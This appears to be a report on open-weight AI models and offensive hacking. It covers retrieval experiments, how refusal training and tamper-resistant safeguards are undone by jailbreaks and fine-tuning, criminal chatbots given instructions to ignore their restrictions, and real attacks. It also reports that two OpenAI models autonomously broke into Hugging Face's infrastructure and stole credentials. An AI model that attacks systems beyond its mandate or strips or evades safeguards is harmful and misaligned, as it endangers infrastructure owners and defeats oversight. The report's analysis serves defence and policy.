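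The xOffense study tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after fine-tuning for penetration testing. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model scored 1.00 on two machines. Retrieval raised its score by 0.20 to 0.80 on a third, by 0.16 on a fourth, and moderately on the other two. Without fine-tuning, the model was still weak on difficult machines even with retrieval, scoring 0.13 on one and 0.25 on another.

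Phung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to make better use of what it read. To test that, one should compare how much each model gained. If T and U are the scores of the trained and untrained models, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without retrieval, the extra benefit to the trained model is

(T₁ − T₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

The trained model's extra benefit from retrieval equals its lead with retrieval minus its lead without it. This can be calculated from the published figures for only one machine, where the lead grew from 0.63 to 0.75, an extra benefit of 0.12. The six machines come from a set of 13 with 152 sub-tasks, or about 12 per machine, so 0.12 represents one or two sub-tasks.

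The untrained model must also have scored higher with retrieval on that machine. Without retrieval, no model scored above 0.71 there, and the untrained model was 0.63 behind the trained one, so it scored at most 0.08. With retrieval it scored 0.25. The result is consistent with training and retrieval reinforcing each other, but a difference this small on one machine is weak evidence.

### Whether the documents fit the task

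Much of the disagreement comes from how relevant the documents were. Yu and colleagues' targets all had publicly known flaws, and the documents supplied tested material for exploiting such flaws. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gains show how much the models depend on earlier exploits. CTF challenges are less likely to match anything in a document store.

Suppose that an agent consults the store in a share c of its runs and finds relevant material in a share r of those. Let u be the chance that relevant material turns a failure into a success, and h the chance that irrelevant material turns a success into a failure, both measured across all runs in which such material appears. The change in the success rate is

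c[ru − (1 − r)h].

Suppose that finding relevant material raises the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points (u = 0.2), and consulting the store without finding any lowers it by 10 (h = 0.1). If the agent consults the store in half its runs and finds relevant material in 40% of those, the overall gain is only one percentage point. If it always consults the store and finds relevant material 90% of the time, the gain is 17 points. These invented values show how the same model could gain almost nothing from retrieval in one experiment and a lot in another.

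Shao and colleagues' results support this explanation. Only 43.8% of the documents their search returned passed an automatic check for relevance. With the same model and agent, other sets of documents lowered the score from 21% to between 15.5% and 17.5%, below the 19% the model achieved with no documents. Giving documents to the agent's planner also lowered the score, to 17%, which suggests that documents are more useful for carrying out a step than for choosing one.

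Relevance may also explain why two studies got different results on the same collection of web challenges. Peng and colleagues' agents mostly did better without their retrieval stores, but Deng and colleagues raised one agent's score from 27% to 38% by adding documentation and instructions it lacked. Deng's team already knew from the agent's failures what was missing, so the agent didn't have to search for it.

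### Whether stronger models gain more

Shao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from retrieval. Their best model did gain the most, but the model that lost the most was the third best of the five without retrieval, so the pattern is not clear. Yu and colleagues ran two of their agents on a larger set of 70 targets with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. All four combinations exploited 14 to 16 more targets with documents than without, so the choice between these two strong models made little difference to the gain.

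Deng and colleagues, by contrast, expect the benefit to shrink as models improve, because newer models already know more about security tools. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the gaps between five agents narrowed. But the only one of the five that they list as using retrieval rose from 34%, five points behind the leader, to 49%, the highest score. The agents differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that retrieval caused the improvement, but it gives little reason to think the benefit disappeared.

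Both views may be partly right. A stronger model needs fewer reminders of its training data but may be better at using facts it wasn't trained on. Tests on old, well-known flaws would mostly measure the first effect.

### Published solutions and lucky runs

A retrieval store may contain instructions for breaking into the same machine the agent is being tested on. OpenAI and Shao et al. both took precautions against this, and both found little benefit from retrieval. Kong et al. don't mention any such precaution in their account of the retrieval experiment. Phung et al. trained their model on solutions from several websites, including the one that supplied the test machines. They say that the training data did not overlap with the tests, but that assurance doesn't cover the retrieval store.

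Leaked solutions could therefore explain some of the gains on practice machines, but probably not all of them, because the untrained xOffense model also had retrieval and still did badly on two machines. A model may need some skill even to follow a published solution.

If the retrieval store contains the answers to a test, the test cannot show whether retrieval helps a model solve new problems. Such a store is still realistic for attacks on well-known flaws that a company has not repaired, because an attacker can also look up how others exploited them.

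Luck is another problem, especially when researchers report only the best of five runs, because retrieval that sometimes helps but often misleads the agent can look excellent. Suppose an agent scores 0.6 on every run without retrieval. With retrieval, it scores 1.0 on one run, when it finds a helpful document, and 0.4 on the other four, when irrelevant documents mislead it. Its best score rises from 0.6 to 1.0, but its average falls from 0.6 to 0.52.

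Larger tests are noisy too. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of m challenges, and its results on the rest never change, the typical difference between two identical runs (the standard deviation) is

√(m/2).

With 20 such challenges, that is about three. The largest change for any model in Shao and colleagues' main comparison was four challenges, so chance could have produced all the gains and losses.

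### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would change only the access to documents and keep the model, scaffold, tools, instructions, test tasks and total budget the same. In Shao and colleagues' study, retrieval raised the cost of each solved challenge from $0.52 to $0.68 for the best model. An agent without retrieval could have spent the difference on more attempts.

Testing two more versions of the agent would help explain the result. Testers could give one version the right passage directly to see whether poor search was the problem, and give the other an irrelevant passage of the same length to measure how much distraction hurts performance. They would also need to record how often each agent consulted its documents, because testing an agent that never reads them reveals little about retrieval.

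The tasks should include flaws published after the model's training ended, where new facts ought to matter most, and the testers should remove solutions to the exact tasks from every source the agent can reach. They should run each version enough times to report an average as well as a best score. Testing whether fine-tuning makes retrieval more useful would require running both the original and the fine-tuned model with and without documents.

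The models should be recent as well. VulnBot's Llama model dates from 2024, and Peng and colleagues' DeepSeek model is older than GLM-5.3. *SoK* (2026), a November 2026 review of published evidence, finds that open-weight models can now discover and validate flaws in real software with about as much autonomy as the best agents had before the restricted frontier models of 2026. An old model may have failed because it couldn't use the document it found, and a current one might succeed with the same document or not need it.

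## What safeguards built into open weights can and cannot prevent

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, keep hazardous material out of its training text, or use training methods that aim to make such protections survive later modification. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards with them, but not filters, monitoring or account checks, which run on the computers of whoever hosts the model.

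A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not delay a team with its own computing cluster. The most encouraging results come from biology and may not carry over to hacking.

### Refusals that depend on stated intent

In refusal training, a developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The tendency to decline becomes part of the parameters, so a private copy refuses too, at least until someone modifies it.

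CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, such as planning an attack, sabotaging a system or evading common defences. Many security tasks are dual-use, so CAISI gave every request an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of the requests when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model past its refusals. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

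CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but don't state a harmful purpose. The model could take up to 300 turns on each, and it never refused. With only ten tasks, a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still refuse none of them about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). GLM-5.2's true refusal rate is probably much lower, though, since it also attempted nearly all the ExploitBench tasks in the Japanese tests.

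GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a stated malicious purpose than to the kind of task requested. A developer might well want this, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers, but the protection then depends on users being honest about their intentions.

Other testers met even less resistance. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that refusals did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones", and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The two agencies conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot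 AI, has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

AISI got occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, but they were too inconsistent to delay the testing. OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused the company's cyber tests in the first place, and even o3, the closed model Wallace and colleagues used for comparison, refused only 0.7% of the time.

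Nearly all of these tests used exercises. A model may help because the task is recognisably an exercise, so the same models might refuse more often if a request named a real company's network. CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests come closest to testing that.

The bigger problem for open models is that people can undo refusal training. AISI says this is often easy for anyone with the weights. Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and lost little of its general ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as released, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

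Many users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because other people share the results. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that hosting sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. If one person spends C on modifying a model and N people use the result, the cost per user is

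C/N,

which is close to zero for a popular model. A safeguard that made modification ten times more expensive might deter the person who would have done the work, but it would not affect copies already in circulation.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found in biology

Data filtering is meant to limit what a model can do. The developer removes hazardous material from the text before the initial training, so that a later user has no hidden knowledge to unlock and must teach the model that material from scratch.

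O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first accepted every document containing fewer than two terms associated with hazardous biology, which was more than 90% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all the rest. In the last phase of training, a milder filter instead sent the rest to a small classifier and kept those it classified as ordinary science. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

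O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score well on such questions without knowing the answers. On the original set, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the filtered models matched the unfiltered one.

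The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters, and the models showed substantial resistance throughout. Existing safeguards that developers add after the initial training had withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

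Further training on material unrelated to biology did not weaken the effect of filtering, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards that the team used for comparison. Even an honest company could therefore remove a protection without knowing it when adapting a model to its own documents.

The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra. They think attackers may find it harder to get good training text. Their biology documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

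Larger models might be more or less resistant, and the essay reports no known rigorous study of how resistance changes with size. If the cost of each step rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same 10,000 steps would cost about $22,000 for a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, which would lower the figure. A cost of $22,000 would deter many individuals but not OpenAI's hypothetical attacker with a seven-figure budget.

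Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the input. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. This test made retrieval look easy, because the model was always given an abstract that contained the answer and didn't have to find it.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can search for a hazardous document could simply read it, in which case the model adds little. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering may still help, because a model that knows nothing about a subject may search for answers badly, just as human novices search less well than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

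Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous topics disrupt its internal processing. It did stop the models from using the abstracts to answer questions, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. The models were small, had no chat training and were tested only on answering questions, so the results reflect factual knowledge more than practical skill.

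OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks less encouraging. It filtered the model's initial training text for hazardous biology and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not made the same cuts. This is a rough comparison, because the two models differ in other ways. Halving the material is also a much weaker measure than removing it. Suppose that a model's score S on a subject rises with the logarithm of the amount N of relevant text:

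S = a + b ln N

Here a and b are constants. Halving N lowers the score by 0.69b, while removing 99% of the text lowers it by 4.6b, more than six times as much. If learning works roughly like this, *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI's result are compatible.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

The same formula suggests that a filter would do less against hacking. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the text from which a model learns to find flaws is recognisably about attacks, and the rest is ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. Removing that 1% would lower the score by only 0.01b. The effect could be larger, because a page about attacks probably teaches more about hacking than a page of ordinary code. But a filter can't remove much of the ordinary material without making the model a worse programmer.

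A textbook on the C language explains that a program must release the memory it has allocated and must not use it afterwards. Every C programmer needs this rule, and breaking it can create a serious security flaw. When an open-source project fixes such a flaw, its public records show the faulty line next to the correction. A model trained on none of this material would be less useful to an attacker, but it would also write less secure code and be worse at fixing other people's code.

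O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They do not expect it to work for general tendencies such as toxicity, which other researchers had tried to filter out with mixed results. Hacking depends partly on precise facts, such as the details of an obscure flaw, and a filter could remove some of those. It also depends on reading a program and noticing mistakes, which a model can learn to do from almost any code. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones, and give offensive and defensive security as their example.

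Filtering a model's pretraining data also does not affect what the model learns later. According to Z.ai's model card, all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, which takes place after pretraining.

A shortage of good training text is much less of an obstacle for attackers in hacking than it might be in biology. Small academic teams have assembled thousands of usable hacking examples using public material and automatic checks.

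Filtering the training data might make a small model less useful to a beginner who runs it offline. Someone would have to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* experiment with hacking data to find out how much.

### Tamper-resistant training since 2024

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard working after someone changes the model's parameters. In one common approach, the developer simulates such changes during training and adjusts the model so that the harmful behaviour is harder to bring back. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that training too much work for most people.

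Researchers began to explore durable safeguards in 2023 because ordinary refusal training was so easy to undo. Policymakers had a reason to be interested too, because some were looking for ways to hold developers liable for harm that other people later do with a model, as Qi, Wei and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Such a developer could cite a durable safeguard in its defense.

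In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published the best-known proposal, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They applied their method to both knowledge about weapons and refusals of harmful requests. They reported that it was the first to withstand the rigorous tests they ran, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible.

Later evaluations found that defences of this kind failed. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues warned against relying on them too heavily. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that safeguards failed in all 21 open models they tested, and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reached a similar conclusion in May 2026.

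The *TamperBench* result is hard to dismiss because five of the 21 models had special defences and Hossain and colleagues set a demanding standard for failure. They counted a safeguard as broken only if the model also kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excluded models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be of much use.

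The study mostly tested models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though it also tested some with 32 and 70 billion. It scored answers to harmful requests by how compliant, specific and convincing they were, not by whether the advice would work. It tested refusals rather than whether a model lacked the knowledge to begin with, so it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

Outside evaluators tend to find that safeguards resist modification much less than their inventors report. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors often describe safeguards that survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that the best last for several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that inventors prepare a model for a narrow range of modifications and then test it against similar ones, whereas an attacker can choose a different kind.

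The more durable methods have also tended to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency, which a developer that competes on ability has little reason to accept. Casper and colleagues suggest starting the defensive training earlier, running it for longer and covering a wider range of modifications, but they acknowledge that methods applied after the initial training may never remove some knowledge completely.

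Even if a method did make it hard to train a model to exploit software flaws, it would probably also make it hard for security teams to train the model to find and repair them.

### Monitoring, classifiers and account bans

Other safeguards work outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that checks a request or answer and can block it. Monitoring can detect a pattern across many requests that each look harmless, and the provider can then ban the account. All of these require someone other than the user to control access to the model, which nobody does when the user runs a private copy.

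Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen, who covered its launch. Z.ai meant these protections to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work, such as fixing bugs, teaching security or testing a system with permission. Only the training is part of the weights, so any time Z.ai spent on screening and monitoring during the two-week delay did little to prevent misuse of private copies.

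Other companies that host an open model may not provide the same protection. Anyone with enough computing power can offer access to the model, and each host decides whether to screen requests, keep records or check who its customers are. A user banned by one host can try another. The developer may ask hosts to follow its rules, but it has no technical way to make them comply.

This also affects how to read published refusal rates. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautions that results might differ on Z.ai's service or another company's. It tested the American models with their companies' classifiers switched on. The comparison therefore shows what an ordinary user of each model would have encountered, but not how much of the difference came from refusal training and how much from the classifiers.

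Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights. Private users can leave it out, but many don't want to. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says such filters can still prevent accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, among other harms, and notes that other developers can build them into their products. For example, a company that puts an open model into a customer-service tool would normally want the filter on.

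Hosted safeguards also miss misuse, and they flagged very little of what the lone hacker in Uren's case did with closed models. But each flag gave the provider a chance to act, which a developer doesn't have when someone runs a private copy of its model.

### How far each safeguard goes with four kinds of user

The two casual users in the table can write requests but can't train a model. One uses a copy that a company hosts, and the other runs a downloaded copy at home. The skilled individual can fine-tune a model on rented chips. The funded team resembles the well-resourced attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test. The skilled individual and the funded team can both run private copies.

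The entries are judgements about hacking unless they mention biology. Casual private users are harder to stop than their skills would suggest, because they can download modified copies of the models.

| Safeguard | Casual user of a hosted copy | Casual user running the model privately | Skilled individual | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops many openly malicious requests, but few requests for exploits that state no harmful purpose | Does the same on an unmodified copy, and little on a copy that someone else has modified | Causes a short delay at most | Has almost no effect |
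| Data filtering | Limits hazardous knowledge in biology; probably has little effect on hacking | Does the same, unless the user supplies the missing documents | Raises costs in biology, where good training text is scarce; probably has little effect on hacking | May cause some delay in biology; probably has very little effect on hacking |
| Tamper-resistant training | Adds little, because this user can't modify the model | Would help only if it reduced the supply of modified copies | Adds some work, but current methods have failed in outside tests | Has little effect with current methods |
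| Monitoring, classifiers and account bans | Give the best protection available, if the host uses them | Have no effect, unless the user keeps a filter that came with the model | Have no effect on a private copy | Have no effect on a private copy |

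## Whether capable open models have changed real attacks and defence

Safeguards do little to stop a determined person from hacking with a private copy of an open-weight model. The resulting harm depends partly on whether closed models are much better and partly on whether attackers use open ones at all. In 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months on cyber tests, and researchers used one of these open models, unmodified, to break into six current versions of Firefox. There is much less evidence from real attacks. No one has shown that the attacker in any of the year's best-documented AI-driven attacks used an open-weight model with extra training in hacking.

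### The lead that closed models hold

In its July 2026 study, which produced the estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, AISI tested each model on 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and vulnerability research, with five attempts per task. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and eight required more than ten years. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

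Open models did less well on long attacks. In ten runs on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The network also had no active defenders, so the models didn't have to avoid being caught.

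A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading models are. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and CAISI's tests show a wide gap between them. CTF-Archive, the second test in the table, is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and the scores are for its "Diamond" version.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
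| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would probably get less offensive help from them than the scores suggest.

CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6 comes from combining several tests. It uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates an ability A for each model and a difficulty D for each task. In the simplest version, the odds that the model solves the task are

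10^((A − D)/400).

A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that were given different tests, but an estimate based on few tests is uncertain, and CAISI had only the ExploitBench results for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 was released in July, a month after GLM-5.2, and was clearly better. UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed an average of 17 steps on the test network "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole network once, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

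GLM-5.3 followed in August and scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models scored 171, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which cautions that some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 also trailed the leaders in Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

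Epoch estimates that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months, and AISI estimates four to seven, but the two organisations seem to measure the lag differently. AISI compares the release dates of an open model and a closed model of similar ability. Epoch appears to count back from October, when it published its estimate, about two months after GLM-5.3 was released. GLM-5.3 was roughly four or five months behind by AISI's method.

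UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that another open model has reached the level of a strong closed model from June. The two models performed similarly on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the institute's earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while the ability of openly available models has risen. The rise in ability probably matters more to defenders than the gap, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough to get in, whether or not a better one exists.

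All these results are for models as released. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models in July and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Further training might close some of the remaining gap.

### What an attempt costs

Open models were also cheaper to run in AISI's July study. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

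These prices can mislead, because a cheap model may need more runs. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the average cost of a success is

c/p.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's low cost of $1.19 doesn't help an attacker if the model never gets through the network. AISI's cost figures for short tasks are more useful because they cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, about 60% less than Opus 4.6 at $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 98% less than Opus 4.5 at $12.50.

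Saving a few dollars per attempt matters to a criminal who makes thousands of attempts and expects most to fail, the kind of attacker Zhuo and colleagues worry about, but not to a spy agency trying to get into one particular ministry. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on the newer ranges cost about $42 each (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether the open model was cheaper on those ranges.

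### Epoch AI's study of the patch gap

Open-source projects often publish the fix for a flaw before users receive the update. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During it, anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version. Doing so used to take considerable expertise and time.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on this problem. The model had only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, it produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

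Once the team had everything set up, a successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox work as a whole cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that work but not all, so the first attack would cost well over $1,000 and later ones much less than the first.

The six successes out of six are also limited evidence, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second flaw, not yet public, to get past Firefox's normal protections. Epoch reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, which failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

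The team used ordinary GLM-5.3 without training it further, although Z.ai had already trained the model to find flaws. They paid companies, including Z.ai, to run it, so they didn't need a private copy. They described the work as a security exercise and met no refusals. The companies could have watched for such use and stopped it, but none did. In this case, the lack of effective checks on hosted copies mattered as much as the public availability of the weights.

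The result fits the pattern in the retrieval experiments, because a published fix is a document about the exact flaw the attacker wants to exploit.

Defenders can respond by delivering fixes faster. Let G be the number of days between the publication of a fix and its arrival on a user's computer, and E the number of days an attacker needs to build a working exploit. The user is exposed for

G − E days,

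or not at all if E is larger than G. In an earlier study of its own models, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median gap between a Firefox fix and its release was 19 days. An attacker who needed two weeks would have had five days to use the exploit, while one who needs two days has 17. If Mozilla delivers the same fix within a week, the slower attacker has no time left and the faster one has five days.

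Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers also keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute them. But browsers are close to the best case, because they download updates automatically and users only have to restart them. Anthropic notes that companies typically take many weeks or months to repair flaws in their business software. Cutting E from two weeks to two days changes little for these companies, since they were already exposed for most of that period. The bigger change is that more people can build the exploit.

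Epoch's experiment was offline and doesn't show that any criminal has done the same. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had broken into the systems of an unnamed Asian government and stolen credentials and other data. A day later Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that Taiwan had been the target, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ministry said it had investigated the sources, methods and extent of the attack, and that the affected agencies had finished dealing with it. The ministry did not mention China, although press reports described the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers.

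The operation ran for four days at the start of July and mapped 21 government systems, according to *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. When one approach failed, the agents switched to another without waiting for instructions. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that they later reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system.

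Accounts differ on how much the attackers had to do themselves. Paganini describes what looks like the first fully autonomous operation of its kind against a government, while CyberScoop's headline, *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, is more cautious. Dream and Tenable both sell security products, so they benefit commercially from reports of a dramatic new threat. But the ministry's confirmation is strong evidence that a serious attack took place.

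The accounts also differ on what the attackers used. CyberScoop writes that they used open-source AI models. Paganini refers to publicly available agents, and Tenable says the attackers built their tool from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Both projects are scaffolds, which can send requests to a closed model through an API or to an open one on the attacker's own machines, so their use doesn't show whether the model was open or closed.

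Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were not yet public at the time, so the strongest open model available to the attackers was probably GLM-5.2, which had been out for about two weeks. If they used it, they had little time for extensive further training, although they could have started earlier with an older model. These accounts do not report any training, but they do describe substantial additions to the scaffold, including software to coordinate up to eight agents at once. The Taiwan case is therefore good evidence that attackers can assemble a capable system from public parts, but not that those parts included an open-weight model.

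### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots as purpose-built hacking models since at least 2023. The best known is WormGPT. When the security company SlashNext drew attention to it in July 2023, its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and trained on material about malicious software. The seller did not disclose the training data, so outsiders could not check the claim.

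Later products under the same name were at least partly relabelled versions of existing models. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, examined two of them. One appeared to pass customers' requests to Grok, a commercial model from xAI, with added instructions to ignore its usual restrictions. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, also with special instructions. Cato thought some further training was possible, but didn't establish that there had been any.

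Neither company compared a chatbot's hacking ability with that of the model underneath it. Without that comparison, buyers can't tell whether a chatbot is more skilled or just refuses less. Sellers therefore have little reason to pay for real training, and a relabelled service costs almost nothing to set up. Some sellers may still have fine-tuned a model, but the public record doesn't show how many.

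Criminals have also taken an interest in unmodified versions of recent open models. In June, Axios quoted Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. These discussions show interest but are not evidence of attacks. They also seem to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 still refused most openly malicious requests even with public jailbreaks, though people on the forums may have found better jailbreaks or learned not to mention their intentions. Someone looking for a jailbreak has presumably not removed the model's refusals by training, so the discussions suggest that at least some criminals were trying the easier method first.

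### Closed models attacked Hugging Face and an open one investigated

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a real defender relying on an open-weight model. An autonomous system of AI agents got into part of the company's infrastructure, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

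On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had driven the attack. It considered both a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had carried out the attack, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. No criminal had directed them, and the attack involved no open-weight model.

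Hugging Face had plenty of AI expertise and a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but it could not identify the model until the developer told it. If the agents had been running on a private copy of an open model, there might have been nobody to tell it. Investigators of the Taiwan attack may well face the same difficulty.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. It describes no further training, so it seems to have used the model as released.

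The speed is the company's own estimate, and since the commercial models refused, nobody knows whether they would have done the job better. A provider could also prevent such refusals by giving trusted investigators a version with fewer restrictions. But running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data on Hugging Face's systems, which that arrangement would not do.

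Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is easier for a company that already has powerful chips and engineers who can use them than for a small hospital, which would probably have to pay a specialist. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

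Z.ai's disclosure programme is the largest public example of defensive work by the developer of a leading open model. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and such training also helps attackers. To the extent that the model found the 2,436 flaws in the company's public ledger, this training has been used for defence. eWeek describes the flaws as "identified" but does not say how many maintainers have confirmed or repaired. Without confirmation, an entry could be a serious vulnerability, a harmless bug or a false alarm.

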